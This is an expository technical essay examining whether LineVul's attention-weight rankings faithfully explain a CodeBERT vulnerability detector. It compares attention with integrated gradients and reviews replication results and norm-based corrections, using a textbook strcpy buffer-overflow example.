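# Attention weights as explanations of vulnerability detectors: the case of LineVul

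## Vulnerability detectors, self-attention and what counts as an explanation

A vulnerability detector is a program that predicts whether source code contains a security flaw. Traditional detectors match code against patterns that experts wrote by hand. Many newer ones are neural networks trained on functions that once needed a security fix and on functions that did not. Most of these networks give a single answer for a whole function. *LineVul* (Fu and Tantithamthavorn, 2022) presented a detector of the same name that also ranks the lines of any function it flags. The ranking comes from attention weights, which are numbers the network computes while making its prediction.

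```c
1  void save_name(struct user *u, const char *name)
2  {
3      char buf[24];
4      strcpy(buf, name);
5      memcpy(&u->id, &next_id, sizeof(u->id));
6      u->name_length = strlen(buf);
7  }
```

Line 3 sets aside 24 bytes. Line 4 copies `name` into them with `strcpy`, which does not check the length and keeps copying until it reaches the zero byte that ends the string. Because the zero byte also needs room, a name of 24 or more characters runs past the end of `buf` and overwrites adjacent memory. This flaw is called a buffer overflow, and its entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, *CWE-120*, lists crashes and the execution of an attacker's code among its consequences. Line 5 also copies memory, but it is safe because it copies exactly as many bytes as the `id` field holds (assuming `next_id` is a global variable of the same type).

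A function-level detector gives all seven lines a single label, vulnerable, while a line-level detector flags line 4. The difference hardly matters with seven lines, but real functions are often much longer. In the dataset that Fu and Tantithamthavorn used, the vulnerable lines make up a median of 7% of a vulnerable function, so a developer who has only the function-level label would read the rest unnecessarily.

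Most detectors nevertheless classify whole functions. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, surveyed 81 papers on machine-learning detectors from 2020 to 2024. In 88% of them the task is to decide whether a function is vulnerable, and 19% work with lines or statements (some papers do both). Risse and colleagues also object to the function-level task itself, because a function's code may not show whether it is vulnerable. For example, `save_name` cannot overflow if every caller first cuts names to 20 characters, but the function alone does not show whether callers do that. They found the same difficulty in more than 90% of the functions in the most widely used datasets. Detectors that score well on such data must get many of their answers from something other than proof of a flaw, which is a good reason to find out what they rely on.

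### From source code to a verdict

LineVul is a fine-tuned version of CodeBERT, a network with 125 million adjustable parameters that Feng, Guo and colleagues presented in *CodeBERT* (2020). LineVul went through two rounds of training. The first, pre-training, needed no security labels. Feng and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in functions and their documentation and trained the network to fill the gaps. They also trained it to spot tokens that a simpler model had swapped in. They used about 2.1 million functions with documentation and 6.4 million without, in Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Ruby.

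The network is first trained on C and C++ during fine-tuning, which continues training on labelled examples of one task and adjusts all the parameters, together with a new output layer. Fu and Tantithamthavorn had 188,636 C and C++ functions, 10,900 of them labelled vulnerable, and trained on 80% of these functions. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which for a single function is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Each label applies to a whole function and does not mark which lines are vulnerable, so any information the network provides about lines is a by-product.

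The finished detector first splits a function into tokens by byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair. This keeps common words whole but splits rare ones. Fu and Tantithamthavorn give the example of the function name `unPremulSkImageToPremul`, which becomes "un", "Prem", "ul", "Sk", "Image", "To", "Prem" and "ul". CodeBERT copies its architecture from a language model that Liu, Ott and colleagues described in *RoBERTa* (2019). Their tokeniser merges bytes instead of characters, so a vocabulary of about 50,000 pieces can represent any text.

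LineVul's input is limited to 512 tokens. Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, retrained LineVul and two similar detectors and had to cut off the end of 426 of the 1,055 vulnerable test functions. A line beyond the cut cannot influence the prediction, and no method that works from the network's internals can point to it.

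Each token then becomes a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of a learned vector for the token and another for its position in the function. This follows the design of *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), the model that RoBERTa refines, although Fu and Tantithamthavorn write of concatenating the two vectors. Twelve layers update these vectors in sequence. In each layer, twelve attention heads work in parallel to mix information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately.

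The tokeniser puts a special start token in front of every function. After the twelfth layer, a linear classifier uses that token's final vector to compute the probability that the function is vulnerable, and LineVul flags the function if the probability exceeds 0.5. The classifier does not receive the final vectors of other tokens, such as `strcpy` and `buf`. If `strcpy` affects the prediction, attention must have carried its information to the start token's vector in one of the twelve layers, perhaps by way of other tokens, because attention is the only operation in the network that moves information between tokens.

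### Self-attention

The formula for what one head does comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are matrices whose rows are the tokens' queries, keys and values, with one row per token. The head computes these by multiplying each token's current vector by three learned matrices. In CodeBERT, each query, key and value has 64 numbers, because the twelve heads split the vector's 768 dimensions between them. The larger the dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key, the more of token $j$'s value goes into the new vector for token $i$.

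Here $d_k$ is the number of components in each key, 64. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so typical scores would be around 8 in size. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k} = 8$ reduces them to around 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this step, large scores would push the softmax into regions where its gradient almost vanishes, which hampers training.

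The softmax turns scores into weights one row of the score matrix at a time, as the formulas in *On Dimension-Free Transformer* (2025) show. It replaces each score with its exponential, divided by the sum of the exponentials in that row. Suppose that `strcpy` has scores of 2, 1 and 0 against three tokens, `buf`, `name` and a semicolon. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The new information for `strcpy` is then 0.67 times the value of `buf`, plus 0.24 times the value of `name`, plus 0.09 times the value of the semicolon. The network combines this with the output of the other heads and adds the result to the vector that `strcpy` already had.

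Because of that division, a row sums to 1 whatever the scores are, so each weight is a share of a fixed total. Even if no token in the function has anything useful to contribute to `strcpy`, the weights in the row for `strcpy` still sum to 1. A row's sum can't serve as its token's score, because it is the same for every token. A token's score has to come from its column, which contains the weights it receives from the tokens of the function.

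For a function of 512 tokens, one attention head produces 262,144 weights, and 12 heads in each of 12 layers produce about 38 million. Getting one number per line of code requires choosing which of these weights to add up. LineVul sums weights over tokens and then over lines.

### From a high weight to a vulnerable line

People naturally read an attention weight as a measure of importance, because the network multiplies a token's value by that weight and because the rest of the function can reach the start token only through attention. The weights are also convenient. Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that attention supplies one weight per input token and that anyone can extract it easily. Vaswani and colleagues had also mentioned, as a side benefit, that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models".

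Fu and Tantithamthavorn briefly argue that the tokens that contribute most to the prediction are likely to be the vulnerable ones. Because they measure contribution by attention, they are making two inferences, one about the model (a line with a high attention weight influenced the prediction) and one about the code (a line that influenced the prediction is probably vulnerable).

The step from weight to influence concerns how the network computes its verdict. It fails if a token with a high weight can have little effect on the verdict, or a token with a low weight can have a large effect. Language processing researchers have argued about this step since 2019. The step from influence to flaw concerns what the network learned from its training data. It fails if the detector reaches correct verdicts from something other than the flaw.

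A successful ranking does not establish either step. Attention weight might concentrate on vulnerable lines for reasons that have little to do with the prediction. For example, if vulnerable lines tended to be long, they would have more tokens to add up. The ranking would still save a developer time, but it would not explain why the detector flagged the function.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and localisation

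An attribution scores each token or line by how much it contributed to a prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating two easily confused properties of such explanations. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model relied on, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. Explanations of vulnerability detectors are also used for localisation, which means pointing to the lines that contain the vulnerability. Researchers check localisation against ground-truth lines, which a dataset labels as vulnerable, usually because the security fix changed or deleted them.

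A detector might have learned to treat any call to `memcpy` as a sign of danger. It would correctly flag `save_name`, but only because of the call on line 5. It would call the function safe if that line were removed, but would still call it vulnerable if line 4, the actual flaw, were removed. A faithful explanation of this verdict therefore has to rank line 5 first, even though that puts the flaw on the wrong line and would baffle a security analyst. An explanation that ranked line 4 first would satisfy the analyst and match the ground truth, but it would misrepresent how the detector reached its verdict.

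Something like this may well happen in practice. Pintore and colleagues describe a CodeBERT detector, trained on the Devign dataset, that correctly flagged a function with a `strcpy` overflow. The relevance scores were low on the `strcpy` line and high on several harmless lines, including a `memcpy` call. In Devign's 10,018 vulnerable functions, `memcpy` occurs 766 times, while `strcpy` appears in only 36 of the functions. This case is suggestive at best, because they give no matching counts for the safe functions, and we can't tell whether `memcpy` predicts the label without them. The relevance scores were also first-layer attention weights, so treating them as evidence of what the detector relied on already assumes that attention is faithful.

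Better evidence comes from an older detector, VulDeePecker, and a method other than attention. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) retrained VulDeePecker on 39,757 code snippets and traced its predictions back to individual tokens with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network. Brackets, operators and the placeholders that stand in for numbers most often ranked among the ten most relevant tokens. Many of those numbers were buffer sizes, and some sizes occur almost only in safe code. For example, 115 of the 116 buffers of 32 bytes were in safe snippets. The placeholders hide the sizes, so VulDeePecker cannot have seen the number 32, but the paper concludes that it was relying on combinations of such artefacts. In support of this conclusion, a much simpler model given only short runs of tokens caught 96% of the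 vulnerable snippets at a false-alarm rate of 2.9%, compared with 82% for VulDeePecker.

If faithfulness and localisation can diverge like this, ground-truth lines cannot be used to test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out more generally that human labels record what a model *should* have used. They add that an explanation has to work for wrong predictions as well as right ones. When a detector flags a safe function, there is no vulnerable line to compare with, but a faithful explanation would still show what in the code caused the false alarm.

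An explanation's usefulness doesn't show that it reflects the model's reasoning either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, even though the highlights would have no connection to how the model reached those answers.

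It is less clear what would count as a test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation method will be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They ask for faithfulness to be judged by degree, which may differ between tasks and even inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a recent thesis, still treats the validation of faithfulness as an open problem. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test is a proxy that relies on assumptions, and the conclusions can change from one task or model to another.

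### Integrated gradients

Studies of attention often compare it with a method built for attribution from the start. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), is among the best known. It scores each part of an input by comparison with a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of any signal:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_{0}^{1}\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

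For a detector, $F$ is the probability of "vulnerable", $x$ holds the vectors of the function's tokens, and $x'$ is the baseline, which for text is usually vectors of zeros. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real function. At each point, the gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in $x_i$. The method averages these gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between $x_i$ and its baseline value. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points comes within about 5% of the integral. A token's score is the sum of the results for the 768 numbers in its vector.

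Using only the gradient at the real input would take less computation, but that gradient can be zero for an input that affects the output. Sundararajan and colleagues use a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 averages a slope of 1 over half the path and a slope of 0 over the other half, then multiplies by the distance of 2. This gives $x$ a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to $F(x)-F(x')$. For example, if a detector gives `save_name` a probability of 0.93 and the baseline 0.03, the token scores sum to 0.90.

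Attention weights are not tied to the output in this way. Bastings and Filippova stress that saliency methods usually follow the entire computation from the input tokens to the prediction, whereas an attention weight comes from a single point in that computation, when the vector for `strcpy` may already contain information from other tokens.

That makes integrated gradients a reasonable yardstick, though not a neutral one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, notes that several different sets of axioms single out integrated gradients, but that each set fixes in advance the class of methods and the path from baseline to input. The baseline must also be chosen, and a function made of zero vectors is not code that anyone could write. Even well-justified methods can disagree. If the output is the smaller of two numbers, and the first rises from 0 to 1 while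 the second rises from 0 to 3, integrated gradients credits the first number with the entire change, while the Shapley-Shubik method from economics credits each with half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer, and they acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs, which are common in code. The overflow in `save_name` depends on both the 24 bytes of line 3 and the unchecked copy in line 4, so any method that gives each line a single score has to divide the credit for the overflow between them.

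## How LineVul turns attention weights into a ranking of lines

Fu and Tantithamthavorn developed LineVul in response to IVDetect, which *Vulnerability Detection with Fine-grained Interpretations* (2021) had introduced a year earlier. Like LineVul, IVDetect first classifies a whole function and then explains the prediction. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Line-Level Vulnerability Localization* (2024) groups the two because localisation is an add-on to function-level detection in both. They differ in how they trace the prediction back to specific code.

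### From sub-graphs to attention

IVDetect represents a function as a program dependence graph. Each statement is a node, and an edge joins two statements if one uses data from the other or controls whether the other runs. In `save_name`, one edge would go from line 3, which creates `buf`, to line 4, which writes to it, and another from line 4 to line 6, which measures the result. IVDetect computes five kinds of features for each statement, including its variable names and its place in the graph. A graph convolutional network, which updates each node with information from its neighbours, then uses these features to compute a score for the function.

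A second program, GNNExplainer, then looks for a small sub-graph that the network scores nearly the same as the whole graph. IVDetect reports the statements in that sub-graph as crucial, on the grounds that the network would not have classified the function as vulnerable without them. But a sub-graph that preserves the score is sufficient for that classification and may not be necessary. If a function contains two overflows, for example, the network might flag it because of either one. Still, GNNExplainer runs the detector on altered graphs and compares the outputs, so its explanation depends on what the detector predicts.

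Fu and Tantithamthavorn had three complaints about IVDetect. It learned its word vectors from the vulnerability dataset alone, without pre-training on a large body of code. It used recurrent networks, which read tokens one after another and tend to lose information over long functions. The sub-graph it returns can also contain many lines, so an analyst has to work out which one is at fault. In `unPremulSkImageToPremul`, their example, a wrong variable type on line 9 lets the program write outside the memory it has reserved. IVDetect returned lines 5, 7, 8 and 9, while LineVul picked out line 9.

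CodeBERT dealt with the first two complaints, because it comes pre-trained and its attention lets any token draw directly on any other. It also provides attention weights, which Fu and Tantithamthavorn call an intrinsic explanation because the model itself produces them, whereas extrinsic methods require a separate tool after training. One run of the network yields both the prediction and the weights, while integrated gradients needs many runs.

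The switch also had two drawbacks. A ranked list of separate lines cannot show the connection between lines 3 and 4 of `save_name` that makes the copy dangerous, whereas a sub-graph containing both lines would. The attention ranking has no equivalent of GNNExplainer's check against the detector's output.

Fu and Tantithamthavorn compared how well LineVul and IVDetect find vulnerable functions, but not how well they find vulnerable lines. They considered IVDetect's sub-graphs too different from LineVul's lines to compare, and they could not get IVDetect's published scripts to run, so they used the function-level figures that IVDetect's developers had reported. LineVul reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.91, against 0.35 for IVDetect. Of the functions LineVul flagged, 97% were labelled vulnerable (precision), and it flagged 86% of all the functions with that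 label (recall).

### Adding up the weights

Fu and Tantithamthavorn describe the line scoring in a few sentences, which leave several choices open. A script by another developer, which runs the released model on a single file and imports LineVul's own scoring functions, shows one way of filling them in:

1. Pad or cut the function to 512 tokens and run the network once, keeping the attention weights.
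2. For each head, add up the weights that each token receives from all tokens.
3. Add these totals across heads, so that each token has one score.
4. Set the scores of the special tokens at the start and end to zero.
5. Add up the token scores on each line, starting a new line at every newline.
6. Sort the lines from the highest score to the lowest.

If $A_{h,i,j}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ in head $h$, the score of token $j$ and the score of line $\ell$ are

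$$s_j=\sum_{h=1}^{12}\sum_{i=1}^{512}A_{h,i,j},\qquad S_\ell=\sum_{j\in\ell}s_j$$

A single head and four tokens are enough to see how this works. Suppose that the head produces these weights, with one row for each token that gives attention and one column for each token that receives it:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.2&0.2&0.4\\0.3&0.1&0.2&0.4\\0.1&0.2&0.3&0.4\\0.2&0.2&0.2&0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

Every row sums to 1 because of the softmax. The columns sum to 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.6. These sums are the token scores, and token 4 has the highest.

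The direction of the sum is easy to misstate. Fu and Tantithamthavorn mention only a sum of attention scores "for each token", which could mean rows or columns. Read literally, Pintore and colleagues' formula sums each row. Every token would then score exactly 12, because each row sums to 1 in each of the 12 heads, and a line's score would be 12 times its number of tokens. The first and last layers would produce identical rankings. Pintore and colleagues report different results for those two layers, so their program must have computed something else, presumably the column sums.

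The script sets the scores of the special tokens to zero because they are not code. Otherwise the start token's score would be added to the first line's, since no newline separates them. The script also converts tab markers to newline markers before it looks for line breaks, so a tab in the middle of a line, such as one that aligns variable names in a column, would split that line in two.

### Long lines score higher

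Suppose that tokens 1 to 3 in the example form one line and token 4 forms another. The first line scores 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 2.4 and the second scores 1.6. The longer line ranks first even though its tokens average 0.8, half the score of token 4.

A line's score is its number of tokens times their average score, so if attention were spread evenly, LineVul would rank lines by length. In `save_name`, counting each name, number and symbol as one token, line 5 has 18 tokens, line 1 has 13, line 6 has 9 and line 4 has 7. Even attention would therefore rank the harmless `memcpy` on line 5 first and the overflow on line 4 fourth. To match line 5's score, line 4's tokens would need about 2.6 times as much attention on average as line 5's.

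Length here means the number of tokens, not characters, so the name `unPremulSkImageToPremul` contributes eight scores to its line, while a common word contributes one. Whole-word tokens would remove this effect, but they would also ruin the detector: when Fu and Tantithamthavorn tried them, F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.42. (Removing the pre-training instead lowered it only to 0.80.)

Dividing each line's score by its number of tokens would reverse the order in the four-token example. However, a line containing only a closing brace could then rank first, ahead of full statements, if the brace happened to receive a lot of attention.

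Adding up a line's token scores is easier to justify for integrated gradients, because the scores of all tokens sum to a change in the detector's output and a line's total is its share of that change. Attention column sums add up to the number of rows, whatever the detector predicts.

Summing will still help localisation if vulnerable lines tend to be longer than others. Fu and Tantithamthavorn did not include a ranking by length alone in their comparisons, so we can't tell how much of LineVul's accuracy comes from the attention weights and how much from the token counts.

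### Functions that are too long or too short

LineVul's 512-token window holds 510 tokens of code and two special tokens, and LineVul drops any code beyond that. It can still correctly flag a longer function from the part it received, but if all the vulnerable lines lie beyond the cut, it will rank only harmless lines. When the cut falls inside a line, that line loses some of its tokens and part of its score. Fu and Tantithamthavorn list the window among the limits of their method, but advise against widening it, to get the most out of CodeBERT's pre-training.

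A less obvious problem arises with short functions, because the tokeniser fills the unused places with padding tokens. Networks of this type normally mask the padding so that no token gives it any weight, but each padding token still has its own query, and therefore a row of weights that sum to 1 across the real tokens. The third-party script includes these rows when it adds up all 512.

If `save_name` were 100 tokens long, 412 of the 512 rows would belong to padding. In the library that LineVul uses, all padding tokens in RoBERTa-type models share the same token and position vectors, so their first-layer rows are identical. About 80% of the weight in the sum would then reflect how well each token's key matches the query of a padding token. That match is a fixed property of the network and does not depend on the other tokens in the function.

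### Twelve layers or one

Fu and Tantithamthavorn write that they sum the attention scores "from each of the 12 Transformer encoder blocks" (layers), but Pintore and colleagues state that LineVul uses the attention of the first layer.

The third-party script is consistent with Pintore and colleagues' account. It selects `attentions[0][0]` from the network's output, which is a list with one entry per layer. The first zero picks the first layer, and the second picks the first function in the batch. This leaves twelve matrices, one for each head of the first layer, which the script adds together.

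CodeBERT has twelve layers and twelve heads per layer, so the two are easy to confuse, especially since the script stores each head's matrix in a variable named `layer_attention`. Someone who read that loop without checking the indices would describe it as a sum over twelve layers, as Fu and Tantithamthavorn do.

Fu and Tantithamthavorn provided neither piece of evidence, but the script's usage example loads `12heads_linevul_model.bin`, the same model file that the *LineVul Replication Package* specifies for reproducing the line-level results. The first layer is therefore the more likely source of the published rankings.

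### What a first-layer score can depend on

The choice of layer matters because a token's query and key in the first layer depend only on the token and its position, while later layers work with vectors that already contain information from other tokens. For example, `strcpy` at position 40 has the same first-layer key in every function.

Consider a fix for `save_name` that inserts this line before the copy:

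```c
    if (strlen(name) >= sizeof(buf)) return;
```

The function now returns early if the name is too long, so line 4 can no longer overflow the buffer. In the first layer, the key of `strcpy` changes only because the token has moved to a later position. Its score may change a little more, since the new tokens add their own rows and take a share of the weight in the existing rows, but any other inserted line would have the same kinds of effects. A first-layer score can reflect that `strcpy` is a suspicious word, but it can reflect only very crudely whether this particular call is safe.

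The score also doesn't depend on the detector's prediction, because the first layer's weights are computed before the other eleven layers and the classifier run. Deleting those layers, or swapping in a classifier that always outputs "safe", would not change the ranking of lines. With integrated gradients, by contrast, a different classifier would generally give different scores.

Using all twelve layers, as Fu and Tantithamthavorn describe, would bring in context, but the ranking still wouldn't depend on the classifier's output. The sum would also still weight every row equally, although the classifier receives only the final vector of the start token, which supplies one row out of 512 in a 512-token window.

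### Whether fine-tuning shapes the weights

The classifier plays no part when LineVul scores the lines of a function, but it was part of training. Fine-tuning adjusts every parameter of the network, including the token vectors and the matrices that produce the first layer's queries and keys. If gathering information about `strcpy` in its early layers helps the detector, training can increase the attention that `strcpy` receives. The first layer's weights could therefore reflect something the detector learned about dangerous code in general, even though they contain nothing about its verdict on the function being scored.

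A simple test of this is to compute line scores for a set of functions using CodeBERT before fine-tuning and compare them with LineVul's scores. If the rankings are nearly the same, they cannot reflect what the detector learned from vulnerability labels, because the model produced them before it was trained on any. If the vulnerable lines rank higher after fine-tuning, that supports the reply, but someone would still need to show that the weights affect the prediction.

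The closest published result comes from Pintore and colleagues, who fine-tuned LineVul on BigVul (the dataset Fu and Tantithamthavorn had used), Devign and PrimeVul, then tested each version on BigVul functions. The PrimeVul version had an F1 below 0.01, and they give no line-level results for it. The BigVul version had an F1 of 0.91, while the Devign version had an F1 of 0.11, about what a detector would get by flagging every function in the test set. Yet the two versions' first-layer scores overlapped with the ground-truth lines to almost the same degree, 0.121 for BigVul and 0.128 for Devign on a scale from 0 to 1.

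So a detector that does very well on these functions and one that is close to useless on them locate the vulnerable lines about equally well. We would expect this if the scores depended little on what the detector learned about BigVul's vulnerabilities during fine-tuning. The comparison doesn't test that directly, because both versions had some fine-tuning and two quite different rankings can have the same average overlap. The measure also counts a missed vulnerable function as zero, which could hide a modest advantage for whichever version missed more of them.

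### The original results

Fu and Tantithamthavorn tested the rankings on vulnerable functions that LineVul had flagged correctly. They compared attention with five other ways of explaining the same detector:

- integrated gradients
- saliency, which uses only the gradient at the real input
- DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input
- DeepLiftSHAP and GradientSHAP, which approximate the Shapley values of game theory.

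They also ran Cppcheck, a conventional analyser that looks for flaws in C and C++ code without any machine learning.

Top-k accuracy is the share of functions with at least one ground-truth line among the k highest-ranked lines. Effort@20%Recall is the share of all code in the test set that an analyst would have to read to find 20% of the vulnerable lines, so lower is better. Recall@1%LOC is the share of vulnerable lines that the analyst would find by reading 1% of the code. The replication package gives these figures:

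| Method | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 | Top-10 | Effort@20%Recall | Recall@1%LOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (LineVul) | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.75% | 24% |
| Saliency | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 1.51% | 13% |
| DeepLift | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 1.51% | 13% |
| DeepLiftSHAP | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 1.51% | 13% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 1.06% | 19% |
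| GradientSHAP | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 1.60% | 13% |
| Cppcheck | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 13% | 4% |

Attention comes first on every measure, and its lead is clearest from third place in the ranking onwards. For the top line alone, it is right in 10% of functions, compared with 9% for integrated gradients and 7% for Cppcheck. The top-10 figure needs careful interpretation because 1,840 of the 10,900 vulnerable functions in the full dataset have fewer than ten lines, so any complete ranking of those would succeed.

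The test set has 504,886 lines, so 0.75% is about 3,800 lines. The two effort measures depend on the function-level detector as well as on the line scores. Fu and Tantithamthavorn order the functions by predicted probability and rank lines only within those that LineVul flags. Since 97% of the flagged functions are labelled vulnerable, an analyst following this ranking would rarely open a safe function. Cppcheck does not use this detector, so its 13% is weak evidence about attention. The comparison with the other five methods is fairer because they all use LineVul's detector.

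Even there, summing may not affect all methods equally. Attention weights are never negative, so every extra token raises a line's score. Integrated gradients can give tokens negative scores, which partly cancel the positive ones when a line has many tokens. Some of the gap between the two methods could therefore come from line length rather than from which tokens each method scores highly.

Padding could matter for the effort measures too. In a padded function, the total weight across the twelve heads is always 12 × 512 = 6,144, so the tokens of a short function score higher on average than those of a long one. The package's command for these measures can sort by line scores. If it puts the lines of all flagged functions into one list, lines from short functions will tend to come first. That would improve the results if vulnerable lines make up a larger share of short functions, as seems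 likely.

### A discrepancy in the false alarms

Fu and Tantithamthavorn also counted initial false alarms, the harmless lines an analyst would read before reaching the first vulnerable one. They report a median of 1 for attention and 3 to 4 for the five other attribution methods. The replication package gives 4.56 for attention, presumably a mean.

The median is hard to reconcile with the top-k figures. A median of 1 would mean that at least half of the functions have a vulnerable line in one of the first two places, but according to the package, only 31% have one in the first three. Even among functions with a hit in the top ten, the share is less than half (31 out of 65). Either the two sets of figures cover different functions or one of them is wrong.

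Results from a later re-implementation are closer to the median. In *LocVul*, Kalouptsoglou, Siavvas and colleagues rebuilt the attention ranking with the replication package as a guide and averaged their results over ten random seeds. They found a median of 2 false alarms, so at least half of their functions had a vulnerable line in the first three places. Their mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first vulnerable line, was 0.436, while the package's top-k figures would allow at most about 0.28.

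Their other results were also somewhat better than the originals:

| Measure | Fu and Tantithamthavorn | Kalouptsoglou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Top-10 accuracy | 65% | 71.4% |
| Effort@20%Recall | 0.75% | 0.61% |
| Recall@1%LOC | 24% | 28.6% |

Kalouptsoglou and colleagues attribute the higher top-10 accuracy mainly to their data cleaning, which removed BigVul functions that were labelled vulnerable but had no information about which lines were vulnerable. They also find it unclear whether the original evaluation covered only correctly flagged functions or false alarms as well. Fu and Tantithamthavorn do specify correctly flagged functions for top-10 accuracy, and at 97% precision, including false alarms would make little difference. Excluding the functions LineVul missed matters more. If LineVul flags 86% of vulnerable functions and ranks a vulnerable line in the top ten for 65%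 of those, it gives an analyst a useful list for about 56% of all vulnerable functions.

LineVul's attention ranking often puts a vulnerable line near the top. A second implementation reproduced this localisation result, at least on the same dataset.

### What Fu and Tantithamthavorn conclude

Fu and Tantithamthavorn conclude from their results that attention locates vulnerable lines better than the alternatives, and they recommend it for making Transformer models more explainable. Tantithamthavorn went further in Monash University's *Unglitching the system*, saying that LineVul can locate vulnerabilities "down to the exact line of code". LineVul does rank individual lines, but its top-1 accuracy of 10% falls far short of that description. Kalouptsoglou and colleagues also object that the ranking includes every line of the function without indicating how many are vulnerable, so an analyst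 doesn't know when to stop reading.

Fu and Tantithamthavorn cite both sides of the dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace had found that attention weights often fail to correlate with gradient-based measures of importance. Fu and Tantithamthavorn summarise Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply as the view that attention can provide meaningful explanations, depending on how explanation is defined and how rigorous the experiments are. They describe LineVul as directly aligned with Wiegreffe and Pinter's findings.

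Fu and Tantithamthavorn's results show a version of the problem that Jain and Wallace had raised. Attention ranks a vulnerable line in the top ten for 65% of functions, and integrated gradients does so for 53%. The two methods must therefore rank the lines differently in at least 12% of functions, although both are supposed to explain the same verdicts by the detector. Fu and Tantithamthavorn prefer attention because it agrees more often with the ground-truth lines. But if the detector relied on harmless lines in some of the functions where the methods differ, the more faithful method there would be the one that agreed less. They did not test which method was more faithful, which would have required changing the weights, or removing the highest-ranked lines, and seeing whether the verdict changed.

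## What attention weights leave out, and methods that correct for it

Attention and integrated gradients can highlight different lines as important to a prediction, partly because an attention weight reflects only one step of the network's computation. It leaves out the value vector it multiplies, the information that bypasses attention, and the classifier at the end. Researchers have developed corrections for these gaps, mostly on natural language and images, and a few have tried them on code.

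### Large weights on short vectors

A head multiplies each weight by a value vector, so a large weight does little if that vector is close to zero. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, bring this out by writing a head's output as a sum with one term per token:

$$y_i=\sum_{j}\alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)W^O$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $x_j$ is token $j$'s current vector. $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn that vector into its value, and $W^O$ turns the value back into a vector of the full 768 numbers. Kobayashi and colleagues measure token $j$'s contribution by the length (norm) of the whole term, $\|\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\|$. Suppose `strcpy` attends to three tokens:

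| Token | Weight | Length of $f(x)$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| semicolon | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| `buf` | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| `name` | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.15 |

The semicolon has twice the weight of `buf` but contributes a fifth as much.

Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. The special token that separates passages received very large weights, but the more weight it received, the shorter its transformed vector was (a rank correlation of −0.69). The effect was weaker for the start token, commas and full stops. For all other tokens, weight and length were almost unrelated (−0.06). BERT also gave common words shorter vectors than rare ones, although its weights hardly varied with frequency. If CodeBERT treats code the same way, attention weights will overstate the contribution of very common tokens such as semicolons and brackets.

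Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a German-to-English translation system and used its attention to match each English word with its German source. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with norms. These error rates measure how well attention locates the matching word (localisation), not how accurately it reflects the way the model produced its output (faithfulness).

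Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, repeated the analysis on CodeBERT with 5,000 Java and 5,000 Python snippets. They compared weights and norms with the code's syntax tree, which groups the tokens of each expression and statement. For each head, they took the pairs of tokens with high scores and counted how many shared a parent in the tree. These are the figures for the best head in several layers, on Python:

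| Layer | Weights | Norms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.8% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 34% | 27.9% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 76.7% |
| 5 | 34.7% | 63.9% |
| 7 | 27% | 26.1% |
| 12 | 37.4% | 48.1% |

In the first layer, the one LineVul's ranking most likely uses, norms agreed with the tree 2.6 times as well as weights did. (For layer 10, Saad and Sharma give two conflicting pairs of figures, one favouring each measure.)

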